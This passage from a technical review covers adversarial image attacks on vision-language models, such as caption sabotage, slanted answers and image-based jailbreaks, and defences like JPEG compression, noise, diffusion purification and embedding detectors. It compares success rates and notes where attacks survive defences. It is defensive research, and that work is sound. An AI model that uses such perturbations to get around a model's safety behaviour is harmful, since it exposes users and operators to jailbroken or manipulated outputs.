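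They asked each model for a one-sentence caption of 5,000 other photos. An attack succeeded if the altered photo's caption had a similarity below 0.7 to the original caption, as measured by CLIP's text encoder. For the clean baseline, they compared two captions of the same unaltered photo. Qwen2.5-VL's two captions fell below that threshold 24.8% of the time.

The 94.2% success rate after compression therefore measures how often captions changed, regardless of what they changed to. The attacker doesn't choose the new caption, and the LLaVA models often just repeated meaningless phrases. Someone could use VEV-UAP to sabotage a chatbot, but not to plant an advertisement in its answers.

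The table summarises these results. All figures except the budget and the JPEG quality are percentages. The jailbreak rows use AdvBench and Llama Guard 3. "All" means the rate fell to or below the clean baseline.

| Model | Attack | Budget | Quality | Before | After | Clean | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Positive slant | 32/255 | not stated | 44 | 23 | 18 | 81 |
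| MiniGPT-4 | Negative slant | 32/255 | not stated | 33 | 10 | 16 | all |
| MiniGPT-4 | Neutral slant | 32/255 | not stated | 70 | 63 | 66 | all |
| InstructBLIP | Toxic continuation | 32/255 | 95 | 77.9 | 75.3 | 62.1 | 16 |
| InstructBLIP | Toxic continuation | 32/255 | 90 | 77.9 | 60.8 | 62.1 | all |
| InstructBLIP | Benign-to-toxic | 32/255 | 95 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 62.1 | 3 |
| InstructBLIP | Benign-to-toxic | 32/255 | 90 | 83.6 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 84 |
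| LLaVA-1.5 | Toxic continuation | 32/255 | 95 | 25.5 | 16.7 | 16.9 | all |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Toxic continuation | 32/255 | 90 | 25.5 | 15.9 | 16.9 | all |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Benign-to-toxic | 32/255 | 95 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 16.9 | 45 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Benign-to-toxic | 32/255 | 90 | 58.6 | 34.8 | 16.9 | 57 |
| LLaVA | VEV-UAP, captions | 16/255 | 90 | 96.7 | 52.0 | 7.6 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VEV-UAP, captions | 16/255 | 90 | 95.3 | 49.1 | 9.2 | 54 |
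| InstructBLIP | VEV-UAP, captions | 16/255 | 90 | 99.1 | 88.9 | 6.9 | 11 |
| MiniGPT-4 | VEV-UAP, captions | 16/255 | 90 | 97.7 | 90.4 | 35.0 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VEV-UAP, captions | 16/255 | 90 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 24.8 | 6 |

### Fewer colour levels

Bit-depth reduction, a cruder method than JPEG, rounds each colour value to one of a small number of levels. Four bits give 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. As with JPEG's coefficients, rounding can erase a small change or enlarge it, in this case to 17.

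Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, compared four-bit reduction with JPEG at Q=50 against transfer attacks. The attacks were optimised on several versions of CLIP to make the attacked model describe a scene of the attacker's choosing. They measured how similar the model's answer was to the target description, so the results don't belong in the table of success rates. The figures below are for SIA-CWA, the strongest of the existing attacks in their defence tests, with a budget of 16/255.

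| Model | No attack | Attack | After four-bit reduction | After JPEG, Q=50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.493 | 0.623 | 0.580 | 0.553 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.490 | 0.591 | 0.544 | 0.527 |
| LLaVA | 0.519 | 0.719 | 0.706 | 0.655 |

On every model, JPEG compression removed more of the attack's effect than bit-depth reduction did, between about a third and two-thirds of it. Bit-depth reduction removed nearly half of the effect on MiniGPT-4 but only 7% on LLaVA. This roughly fits the arithmetic of rounding, since an attack with a budget of 16/255 can move a pixel value by almost a full level.

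Guo and colleagues also tested their own attack, AdvDiffVLM, which uses a diffusion model to redraw the picture with traces of the target scene in it. JPEG removed only 11% of its effect on LLaVA and 14% on BLIP-2, and bit-depth reduction removed less. AdvDiffVLM does not limit how much it alters each pixel, so it may make larger changes than attacks that do. Its changes also form recognisable shapes, which JPEG is designed to preserve.

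### What explains the spread?

The quality setting is the most obvious possible explanation. Q=90 and Q=95 are both mild enough that rounding should leave most of a 32/255 perturbation in place, but on AdvBench, compression at Q=90 removed more than half of the effect of both jailbreaks on both models.

The two models also responded differently to the change in quality. On LLaVA-1.5, most of the drop had already happened at Q=95, which fits colour subsampling, since JPEG software usually applies it at every quality setting. On InstructBLIP, the new attack barely weakened at Q=95 but lost most of its effect at Q=90. If subsampling was the same at both settings, it can't explain that loss, so rounding must have contributed, even though the rounding errors were small compared with the perturbation.

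Stronger compression would probably help further. The clearest test comes from robotics, where *DRIFT* (2026) used an altered patch in the scene to attack models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. At JPEG quality 75 and above, the attack succeeded in 75–100% of trials on two of four sets of tasks. At a quality of about 50–60 and below, it succeeded in only 0–12% of trials on three of the four.

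But no single setting is safe against every attack. *V-Attack* (2025), which also targets value vectors, reports that its attack is considerably robust to compression at Q=75 on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and Guo and colleagues' attacks kept much of their effect at Q=50. Kim and colleagues tested VEV-UAP only at Q=90, so their results don't show whether heavier compression would stop it. Räber and colleagues' work on classifiers suggests it might, because their vision transformer recovered almost none of its lost accuracy at Q=75 but most of it at Q=10.

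The perturbation budget doesn't fully explain which attacks survive compression. VEV-UAP survived better than the slanted pictures and most of the jailbreaks, despite having half their budget. A larger budget should still help any given attack survive, as it did against compression on image classifiers. The caption and jailbreak tests each used a single budget under compression, so we can't tell from them how much it helps. Zhang and colleagues varied the budget, but without a defence. Halving it to 16/255 cut the rate of positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 26%, only eight points above the clean baseline.

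VEV-UAP may survive compression because it is universal. A perturbation that works on thousands of photos can't depend on the exact pixels of one of them, so it might also tolerate small changes to those pixels. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Kim and colleagues made universal versions of three earlier attacks, using the same training photos and budget, and compression still removed up to 61% of their effect on captions. They didn't compare VEV-UAP with a version made for a single photo, which would test the idea directly.

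The same experiment is a fair test of the attack's objective, the quantity the attacker optimises. After compression, VEV-UAP was still the most successful of the four attacks on every model, and Kim and colleagues call it substantially more robust. On the two LLaVA models, however, this is mostly because it was stronger to begin with. On LLaVA-1.5, compression removed 54% of its effect, compared with 28%, 42% and 61% for the others. On InstructBLIP, the objective did make a difference. VEV-UAP lost 11% of its effect, an attack that pushed the picture's embedding away from its correct label lost 27%, and the other two became slightly stronger.

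The vision encoder seems to matter more. Compression removed about half of VEV-UAP's effect on LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, which use versions of CLIP, but only 11% and 12% on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which share another encoder, EVA-CLIP. The language model can't be the cause, because InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 both use Vicuna-13B. The attack on the correct label also lost more of its effect on the CLIP models (50% and 61%) than on the EVA-CLIP ones (27% and 29%). The jailbreaks mostly follow the same pattern. At Q=90, compression removed a larger share of the benign-to-toxic attack's effect on LLaVA-1.5 than on InstructBLIP in four of the five test collections. It is unclear why perturbations made for CLIP are more fragile. Picture resolution is an unlikely reason, since LLaVA's encoder works at 224×224 pixels and LLaVA-1.5's at 336×336.

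The type of picture may also matter. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) reports that, after JPEG compression, its attack on MiniGPT-4 succeeded on 8% of everyday scenes, 22% of ImageNet photos and 28% of photos containing text. The attack may have been stronger on photos with text even before compression, so these figures alone don't show that JPEG protects them less.

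Compression removed 81% of the positive slant on MiniGPT-4 but only 12% of VEV-UAP's effect on captions. Both tests used a MiniGPT-4 with the same encoder, so the encoder can't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that steering a model is harder than confusing it. To get a relevant answer with a chosen slant, the attacker needs the perturbation to affect the model in a particular way, and a small disturbance can spoil that. A damaged perturbation can still ruin a caption, because almost any large error will do.

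Kim and colleagues' results are a partial check. When they counted a caption as ruined only if its similarity fell below 0.6, the share of VEV-UAP's effect that compression removed rose from 54% to 64% on LLaVA-1.5, but only from 6% to 8% on Qwen2.5-VL. However, a stricter threshold doesn't require the attacker to control the answer, and the tests on MiniGPT-4 also differed in budget and possibly in JPEG quality. Running both attacks on one model with the same settings would separate these explanations.

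## Do added noise and diffusion purification work better?

Purifying images with a diffusion model has protected several open vision-language models about as well as JPEG compression against some attacks, and far better against others. Its main drawback is that it blurs or redraws fine detail such as text. Adding random noise is simpler, but the evidence for it is mixed. In one study, noise restored much of LLaVA's ability to describe attacked images, while in another it failed to stop MiniGPT-4 from giving slanted answers.

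### How noise could help

To add noise, software adds a separate random number to each colour value in the picture. In Gaussian noise, the numbers come from a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ (sigma), sets their typical size. In uniform noise, every number within a fixed range is equally likely.

Added noise leaves the perturbation in place and puts unrelated changes on top of it, whereas JPEG can erase part of it. The attacker tuned the perturbation to a particular model and usually to a particular picture, so it may stop working once every colour value has shifted a little. The picture's content should still be recognisable, as a dog is in a grainy photo.

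Not all added noise helps. In Dziugaite and colleagues' shuffling test, random error of the same size as JPEG's changes made adversarial photos harder for OverFeat to classify.

A theorem about image classifiers gives some idea of how much noise would be enough. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved it in 2019 for randomised smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and the most common label wins. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, build their own defence on this result. An attacker can't change the winning label as long as

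‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) )

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the overall size of the perturbation (its L2 norm), *p*₁ is the share of noisy copies of the clean picture that get the right label, and *p*₂ is the share that get the next most common label. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 99% becomes 2.33 and 1% becomes −2.33.

Shifting all 150,528 colour values of a 224×224 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 12.2. For the guarantee to cover it, σ would have to exceed 5.2, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, even if the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly and gives the other 1% a single wrong label. No photo would be recognisable under that much noise. With a more realistic σ of 0.25, the guarantee covers a shift of only about 0.4/255 per colour value.

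The theorem therefore gives no guarantee at the budgets that most attackers use. But it describes the worst possible perturbation, which an attacker who doesn't know about the noise is unlikely to have found. Only experiments can show how much the noise helps against an ordinary attack.

### Restoring LLaVA's captions

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested added noise on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. The attack was untargeted, so it only had to make the model's captions and answers wrong. It ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, for 100 steps against several correct captions or answers for each picture. It then repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on any picture where it had failed.

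The table shows how LLaVA performed without noise at a budget of 8/255, first with its standard CLIP encoder and then with encoders trained to resist attacks. Caption scores use CIDEr, which compares a model's caption with human-written captions and can exceed 100. Question scores are percentages of correct answers. Each figure is an average over several test collections, with 500 pictures from each.

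| Vision encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

Sim-CLIP and FARE are versions of CLIP that were fine-tuned on adversarial images, while AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on adversarial images throughout, using a very large web dataset.

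Malik and colleagues report that adding uniform or Gaussian noise raised the standard model's scores from near zero to levels comparable with robust models, and left its performance on clean images largely intact. They plot the recovered scores but don't give the values. "Comparable with robust models" is also loose, because the robust encoders' caption scores range from 11 to 42, and even the highest is less than half of LLaVA's score without an attack.

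Malik and colleagues call this a black-box setting, but their attacker has the model's weights and lacks only knowledge of the defence. In the main test, the attacker prepared for noise by averaging over noisy copies of each picture. Another test, with an attacker who didn't expect noise, also showed large gains. The researchers caution that the protection doesn't extend to an attacker who knows the whole defence.

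To find out why noise helped, they compared the vectors that LLaVA's language model receives for a clean picture and for its attacked version. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.53 without noise and rose to 0.71 as they added more uniform noise to the attacked picture. Noise also moved the vectors of attacked pictures much further than those of clean ones.

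Malik and colleagues conclude that a perturbation pushes a picture's representation into a fragile region, away from where natural pictures lie, and that noise moves it back towards them. The rise in similarity supports this, because noise that merely scrambled the representation wouldn't bring it closer to the clean one. But the recovery is partial, covering about two-fifths of the distance from 0.53 to 1. It is also hard to judge how much damage a similarity of 0.53 represents without knowing the figure for two unrelated pictures, which varies a great deal between models. Zhang and colleagues found that it was 0.23 in their version of LLaVA and 0.54 in MiniGPT-4.

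Malik and colleagues also tested a LLaVA that combined the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L with a projection and language model they had trained on attacked pictures. Its similarity was already about 0.95 without noise and barely changed as they added it, so noise helped the robust models much less.

An operator also has to limit the noise because it can make the model worse at describing ordinary pictures. In a separate test without any attack, Malik and colleagues applied five levels of Gaussian noise to photos. The standard model's caption score was 34% lower at the strongest level than at the mildest.

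### Failing to stop slanted answers

Zhang and colleagues tested Gaussian noise and DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purification method, on the images they had made with a budget of 32/255 to slant MiniGPT-4's answers. The table gives the percentage of answers with the tone the attacker wanted and repeats the JPEG results for comparison.

| | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 18 | 16 | 66 |
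| Attack, no defence | 44 | 33 | 70 |
| Attack, Gaussian noise | 66 | 32 | 64 |
| Attack, JPEG | 23 | 10 | 63 |
| Attack, DiffPure | 23 | 11 | 72 |

Zhang and colleagues write that noise and DiffPure give results similar to JPEG's, and that all three defences block the attack. Their table contradicts this for noise. With noise, the success rate for negative answers fell by only one point and remained twice the clean baseline. For positive answers it rose from 44% to 66%, above the 61% that MiniGPT-4 reached when they simply told it to be positive. The neutral rate fell below the clean baseline, but the attack had raised it by only four points.

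On these figures, Gaussian noise didn't protect MiniGPT-4. The 66% may be a misprint, since it is hard to see why noise would strengthen the attack by half, and 66 is also the clean rate for neutral answers. But correcting it wouldn't support the claim, because the negative result would still show almost no effect. Noise also made little difference to a second version of the attack, which confined the changes to a visible patch.

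Noise probably helped LLaVA and not MiniGPT-4 partly because the perturbation budgets differed. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32/255, four times the 8/255 that Malik and colleagues allowed. In the smoothing theorem, the noise needed grows in proportion to the perturbation, so noise strong enough for 8/255 might be far too weak for 32/255. Zhang and colleagues don't state how much noise they added. If they added only a little, the attack would be almost unaffected, much as it was for negative answers.

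The models also differ. MiniGPT-4 uses the EVA-CLIP encoder. When Kim and colleagues attacked captions, JPEG compression removed far less of the attack's effect on models with that encoder than on LLaVA. Perturbations made for EVA-CLIP may be harder to disrupt with either compression or noise.

If steering a model takes more precision than confusing it, noise should have been more effective against the slanted answers. That explanation fitted the JPEG results, but here noise was less effective against them. The way the two studies measured success may explain this. A caption score rises as soon as the model recognises some of the picture's content again. Zhang and colleagues' attack left the content recognisable, so noise could succeed only by removing the slant. Testing both attacks on one model at several noise levels would show which of these differences matters, but neither study did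 so.

### DiffPure, step by step

Weili Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It also adds noise to the picture, but then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before the picture reaches the vision encoder.

The first step mixes the incoming picture with Gaussian noise. The operator chooses a time *t* between 0 and 1, and the software computes

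*x*(*t*) = √α(*t*) · *x*(0) + √(1 − α(*t*)) · *n*

where *x*(0) is the incoming picture, perturbation included, and *n* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The quantity α(*t*) starts at 1 and falls towards 0, so the picture fades as the noise grows. Its exact value depends on a schedule β, which sets how fast the noise comes in:

α(*t*) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ β(*s*) d*s* )

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20. The table shows how this schedule affects a picture, assuming the diffusion model uses the usual brightness scale of −1 to 1. The last column gives the noise on the ordinary scale of 0 to 255.

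| Time *t* | Strength of the picture | Standard deviation of the noise, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.7% | 10 |
| 0.04 | 99.0% | 18 |
| 0.075 | 96.9% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 122 |

At *t* = 0.075, the setting Fu and colleagues used for DiffPure, the picture and the perturbation have hardly faded, but noise with a typical size of 32 levels masks a perturbation of perhaps 4 or 8 levels.

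In the second step, the diffusion model runs backwards from *t* to 0. It was trained on many photos with added noise to estimate, at each noise level, which small change would make a noisy picture more like a real one. The software applies this change, lowers *t* slightly and repeats. Large shapes still show through the noise, so the model rebuilds them. The noise hides the faint perturbation, and nothing in the training photos would lead the model to recreate it.

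Choosing *t* involves a compromise. If there is too little noise, it doesn't hide the perturbation, and the diffusion model may preserve it as part of the picture. If there is too much, the noise also covers real detail, such as small letters or a distant face, and the model replaces it with something plausible. The result depends on the model's training photos, so it may reconstruct unusual pictures incorrectly.

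On MiniGPT-4, DiffPure did about as well as JPEG against Zhang and colleagues' slanted pictures. It removed 81% of the attack's effect on positive answers and brought negative answers below the clean baseline. The neutral rate rose by two points, to 72%. As with JPEG, Zhang and colleagues didn't test the defence on clean pictures, so it isn't clear whether the rise is due to chance or purification.

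### Larger perturbations

Fu and colleagues found a clearer difference between compression and purification in tests on LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. They used an untargeted attack very like Malik and colleagues', and the attacker didn't know about the defences. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of photos from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

| Defence | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
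|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 106.4 | 77.2 | 5.0 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 108.4 | 105.0 | 100.0 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 119.6 | 116.9 | 109.7 |

JPEG-DL is a form of JPEG compression with trainable settings, and DiffCAP is Fu and colleagues' own method. Against perturbations of 2/255, JPEG-DL and DiffPure recovered nearly the same amount of lost performance. At 16/255, JPEG-DL had almost no effect, while DiffPure still recovered 86% of the performance lost to the attack. The pattern was the same on OpenFlamingo, another open model. Heavier JPEG compression might have stayed effective against larger perturbations, as it did for Räber and colleagues' vision transformer, but Fu and colleagues didn't vary its strength.

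Purification can change an image more than the attack did. Fu and colleagues measured how far purified images were from the originals after an attack limited to 4 brightness levels per pixel (4/255). Their figures for LLaVA on COCO correspond to a typical error of about 14 levels for DiffPure and 8 for DiffCAP, both larger than the attacker's limit. Purification replaces a small error designed to mislead the model with a larger one that has no such design.

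Fu and colleagues also report that purification beats robust encoders by a wide margin. With FARE, for example, LLaVA scored 40.9 at 4/255, compared with 105.0 with DiffPure. The comparison unfairly favours purification, because the attacker computed gradients through FARE's weights but optimised the picture against DiffPure as if there were no defence. Malik and colleagues' comparison between noise and robust encoders has a milder form of the same problem, since their attacker did prepare for noise.

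CLIPure, another method Fu and colleagues tested, purifies CLIP's embedding of the picture instead of the pixels. It worked well when CLIP was sorting pictures into categories, raising accuracy on one collection from zero to 80% at 4/255, but it did almost nothing for LLaVA's captions, which scored 3.4. Fu and colleagues suggest that it helped so little with captions because it repairs only the single vector that summarises the whole picture, while a language model writing a caption relies on the vectors for individual patches.

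### Losing the small print

The drawback of purification is clearest with questions about text in an image, such as a letter on a sign. TextVQA is a collection of such questions, and the table shows the percentage that LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly in Fu and colleagues' tests.

| Defence | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| JPEG-DL | 34.6 | 27.2 | 21.1 |
| DiffPure | 20.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 |
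| DiffCAP | 28.3 | 29.0 | 28.9 |

DiffPure gave almost the same result on attacked and unattacked pictures, so the remaining errors came from the purification itself. Purifying unaltered pictures made LLaVA lose more than two-fifths of its correct answers. JPEG-DL kept text in the pictures more legible and did better than DiffPure at a perturbation of 2/255, but not at 4/255.

On VQAv2, a dataset of more general questions, DiffPure reduced LLaVA's accuracy on unaltered pictures only from 74.5% to 67.3%. It would therefore do much less damage to a chatbot whose users mostly ask about holiday photos than to one whose users upload receipts.

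### Deciding when to stop

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every picture, while DiffCAP tries to add only as much as each picture needs. DiffCAP computes an embedding of the incoming picture, adds a little noise (a step of 0.01 in *t*), and computes the embedding again. It keeps adding noise in these steps until the cosine similarity between consecutive embeddings reaches 0.96, then runs the diffusion model backwards from that point.

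The reasoning resembles Malik and colleagues' explanation of why noise works. If an attacked picture is in a fragile region, the first noise added should change its embedding a lot. Once more noise changes the embedding little, the picture has presumably left that region.

Fu and colleagues chose the threshold by adding noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures until the two groups' similarity scores looked alike. They set the threshold at the clean pictures' average score at that point. It varied little, from 0.95 for colour photos to 0.97 for black-and-white sketches, and from 0.956 to 0.967 across five versions of CLIP. But it depends on the step size, because a larger step changes the embedding more.

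DiffCAP beat DiffPure in every caption and question test, and Fu and colleagues say it needed roughly two-thirds fewer diffusion steps. They credit the stopping rule for the gain, but much of it seems to come from using less noise. When they ran DiffPure at *t* = 0.02 instead of 0.075, DiffCAP's lead on LLaVA's captions shrank from 11.2 points to 5.2 at 2/255, and from 11.9 to 5.9 at 4/255. They tried only these two fixed settings, so a value in between might have narrowed the lead further.

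Against stronger attacks, a low fixed noise setting did worse than a higher one. At a budget of 8/255, with an attack that took the defence into account, DiffCAP scored 18.2 points higher than DiffPure set to *t* = 0.02 and 11.7 points higher than DiffPure set to *t* = 0.075. This is the best evidence for adjusting the noise to each image, since no single setting was better at every budget.

But DiffCAP's rule wasn't fully automatic either. For attacks above 4/255, Fu and colleagues set a minimum of *t* = 0.04 by hand to ensure enough noise. An operator doesn't know an attack's strength in advance, so would have to apply that minimum to every image or risk stopping too early.

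The encoder used to decide when to stop may be part of the problem. To save computation, DiffCAP checks the embedding from a small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, but the attack on LLaVA-1.5 targets the larger ViT-L/14. A perturbation made for the large encoder might barely change the small encoder's embedding, in which case a stable embedding would be weak evidence that the perturbation no longer works. Fu and colleagues found that the choice of encoder hardly affected their results, but they tested this on image classification, not on LLaVA.

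The DiffCAP paper also proves that with enough noise, a classifier will give an attacked picture its original label. The proof extends the smoothing theorem and shares its main difficulty, which is the assumption that the classifier would recognise the clean picture at every noise level up to *t* = 1, where less than 1% of the picture's strength remains. The experiments are much better evidence for DiffCAP than the theorem.

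### Chosen captions and jailbreaks

Most of the attacks Fu and colleagues tested only had to spoil the model's answer. They also tested DiffCAP on the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 against AttackVLM, an attack designed to make a model describe a scene of the attacker's choosing. They used CLIP's text encoders to score how closely the model's answer matched the attacker's target description.

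Clean pictures scored 0.419 on average, because any two descriptions have something in common. Pictures optimised on an open CLIP encoder and then shown to MiniGPT-4 raised the score to 0.730, and DiffCAP lowered it to 0.465. A stronger version of the attack, which also used MiniGPT-4's answers to refine the pictures, scored 0.763 without a defence and 0.435 with DiffCAP. DiffCAP removed 85% of the first attack's increase over the clean score and 95% of the second's. The stronger attack may have depended on finer adjustments, which noise would destroy more easily.

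For jailbreaks, Fu and colleagues used Qi and colleagues' attack on the same model, MiniGPT-4, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 40 harmful requests. The model broke its rules on 16 requests with a clean picture, 24 with the attacked picture and 14 after DiffCAP had purified it. The change was largest for the 13 requests about crime, where the count rose from 6 to 12 under attack and fell to 5 after purification.

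The difference between 14 and 16 is too small to show that purification makes the model safer than it is with a clean picture. DiffCAP removed the attack's effect, but MiniGPT-4 still complied with about a third of the requests. Fu and colleagues also didn't test jailbreak pictures with changes larger than 16/255, which a jailbreaker is free to use.

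## Can an adversarial image be recognised from the model's internal signals?

Purification damages small print because it redraws every image, including clean ones. A detector avoids this by leaving images unchanged. Several detectors recognise nearly all the adversarial images they have been tested on. But a signal that works on one model can fail on another. Most of the near-perfect scores also come from CLIP-style models that classify or match images, or from tests where the detector could have picked up the attacker's harmful request rather than the adversarial image.

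### Comparing a picture with altered copies of itself

The simplest detector makes a few altered copies of the incoming picture, such as blurred or flipped versions, and compares their embeddings with the original's. The copies still show the same thing, so a clean picture's embedding should barely change. Altering an adversarial picture may disrupt the perturbation and change the embedding a lot. DiffCAP uses a similar idea to decide how much noise to add.

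Zhang and colleagues tested this on the adversarial images they had made for all twelve of their attack aims with a perturbation budget of 32/255. They altered each image in six ways and measured the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of each altered copy. The table gives the averages.

| | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 0.860 | 0.496 | 0.452 |
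| Adversarial pictures | 0.605 | 0.310 | 0.396 |

A detector's accuracy depends on the gap between these averages and on how much the scores vary from picture to picture. Zhang and colleagues don't report an AUROC, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough calculation. If the scores of clean and adversarial pictures each follow a bell curve, then

AUROC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

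Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for clean pictures, μ₂ and σ₂ are the same for adversarial ones, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With JPEG compression, clean pictures on MiniGPT-4 had a mean of 0.880 and a standard deviation of 0.079, while adversarial ones had 0.555 and 0.114. This gives Φ(0.325/0.139), or about 0.99. For LLaVA's averages, with standard deviations of 0.174 and 0.153, the formula gives about 0.60, which is not much better than guessing.

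The next table applies the same formula to each alteration. The figures are calculated from the published means and standard deviations, not measured by Zhang and colleagues.

| Alteration | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Blur | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random shift, rotation or scaling | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Colour jitter | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
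| Horizontal flip | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Change of perspective | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

These estimates are rough because they are based on only 15 original pictures. They also assume a bell curve, which fits poorly when scores cluster near the maximum of 1, as they do for flipped clean pictures on MiniGPT-4. The difference between the models is still large. With the same assumptions and a false positive rate of 5%, the compression test would catch about 96% of adversarial pictures on MiniGPT-4, while a test based on LLaVA's averages would catch about 7%.

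Colour jitter, which randomly shifts a picture's colours, reverses the result on LLaVA. Adversarial pictures had an average similarity of 0.407 to their jittered copies, compared with 0.337 for clean pictures, so a detector that flagged low similarity would flag clean pictures more often than adversarial ones. No single alteration is best on all three models. Blur is the most useful on LLaVA but the least useful on MiniGPT-4.

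On MiniGPT-4, compressing an adversarial picture changed its embedding almost as much as swapping it for an unrelated picture would, which fits the theory that the perturbation is fragile. On LLaVA, clean pictures fail the test too. Their similarity to their own compressed copies averaged only 0.417, although compression usually makes little visible difference to a photo. If the test compared embeddings patch by patch, that might explain why flipping a picture lowers its score, but not why compression does, because compression doesn't move anything to a different patch. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the low scores, and conclude only that the method may work for some models.

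### Measuring the distance from clean pictures

Another approach compares the incoming picture with a collection of clean ones. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, tested four ways of measuring how unusual an embedding is:

- The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the ten closest clean embeddings.
- Kernel density estimation measures how densely clean embeddings surround the new one.
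- Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of clean neighbours grows with distance. It is high when the neighbours are all about equally far away.
- Mahalanobis distance measures how far the embedding is from the average clean one, allowing for how much clean embeddings vary in each direction.

The formula for the last is

distance = √( (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ) )

where *z* is the picture's embedding, μ is the average clean embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how clean embeddings vary. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A shift of 5 in the first direction is half a standard deviation and quite ordinary. The same shift in the second is five standard deviations.

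This adjustment matters because embeddings from CLIP and similar models vary mostly in a few directions. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that attacks on CLIP pushed embeddings in directions rarely seen with clean images. They also prove that, on average, an adversarial embedding is farther from a random clean embedding than another clean embedding is. The proof assumes that clean embeddings lie within some small distance of a surface and that the adversarial embedding is more than three times that distance from it. Experiments are needed to check whether real attacks move embeddings that far.

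The researchers tested the method on classifying pictures and on matching pictures with captions, not on chatbots. The models were two versions of CLIP, plus ALBEF and TCL, which have an extra encoder that fuses the picture's embedding with the text's. The attacks had a budget of 8/255. They used 80% of the clean and adversarial pictures to set thresholds or train the detector, and tested it on the rest. The table gives AUROCs for ImageNet pictures.

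| Model | What the attack changes | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Density | Intrinsic dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | Picture's embedding | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ALBEF | Picture's embedding | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ALBEF | Fused embedding | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

Detection was nearly perfect when the attack targeted the embedding that the detector measured. When the attack targeted the fused embedding instead, the nearest-neighbour score was hardly better than guessing. In the caption-matching test on TCL, it was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.33 to 0.34, because adversarial pictures were usually closer to their clean neighbours than clean pictures were. These attacks therefore can't have met the theorem's condition.

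This is a concern for chatbots because an attack on a chatbot's answers can resemble the attack on the fused embedding. The attacker optimises the language model's output and has no reason to push the image's summary vector far from normal. Attacks through the vision encoder alone, like those of Zini and colleagues, may be easier to spot. But LLaVA reads vectors for individual patches, whereas Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' attacks targeted the summary vector. This mismatch between patch and summary vectors may also be why CLIPure did so little for LLaVA's captions.

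Detection also depends on which clean pictures are used. Against the attack on ALBEF's fused embedding, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of tiny pictures, but 0.81 on the much more varied ImageNet. Chatbot users upload screenshots, receipts and drawings as well as photos, so a normal embedding would be even harder to define.

### Checking a picture against general prompts

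CLIP can score how well a picture matches any piece of text. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses the pattern of these scores to detect attacks. The method compares each picture with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants, and summarises the scores in 43 numbers.

Of these numbers, 28 describe the scores within the seven groups, such as the average and the highest. Others measure how evenly the matches spread over the groups and how far they depart from those of clean pictures. Another checks whether prompts with similar meanings get similar scores:

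*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)²

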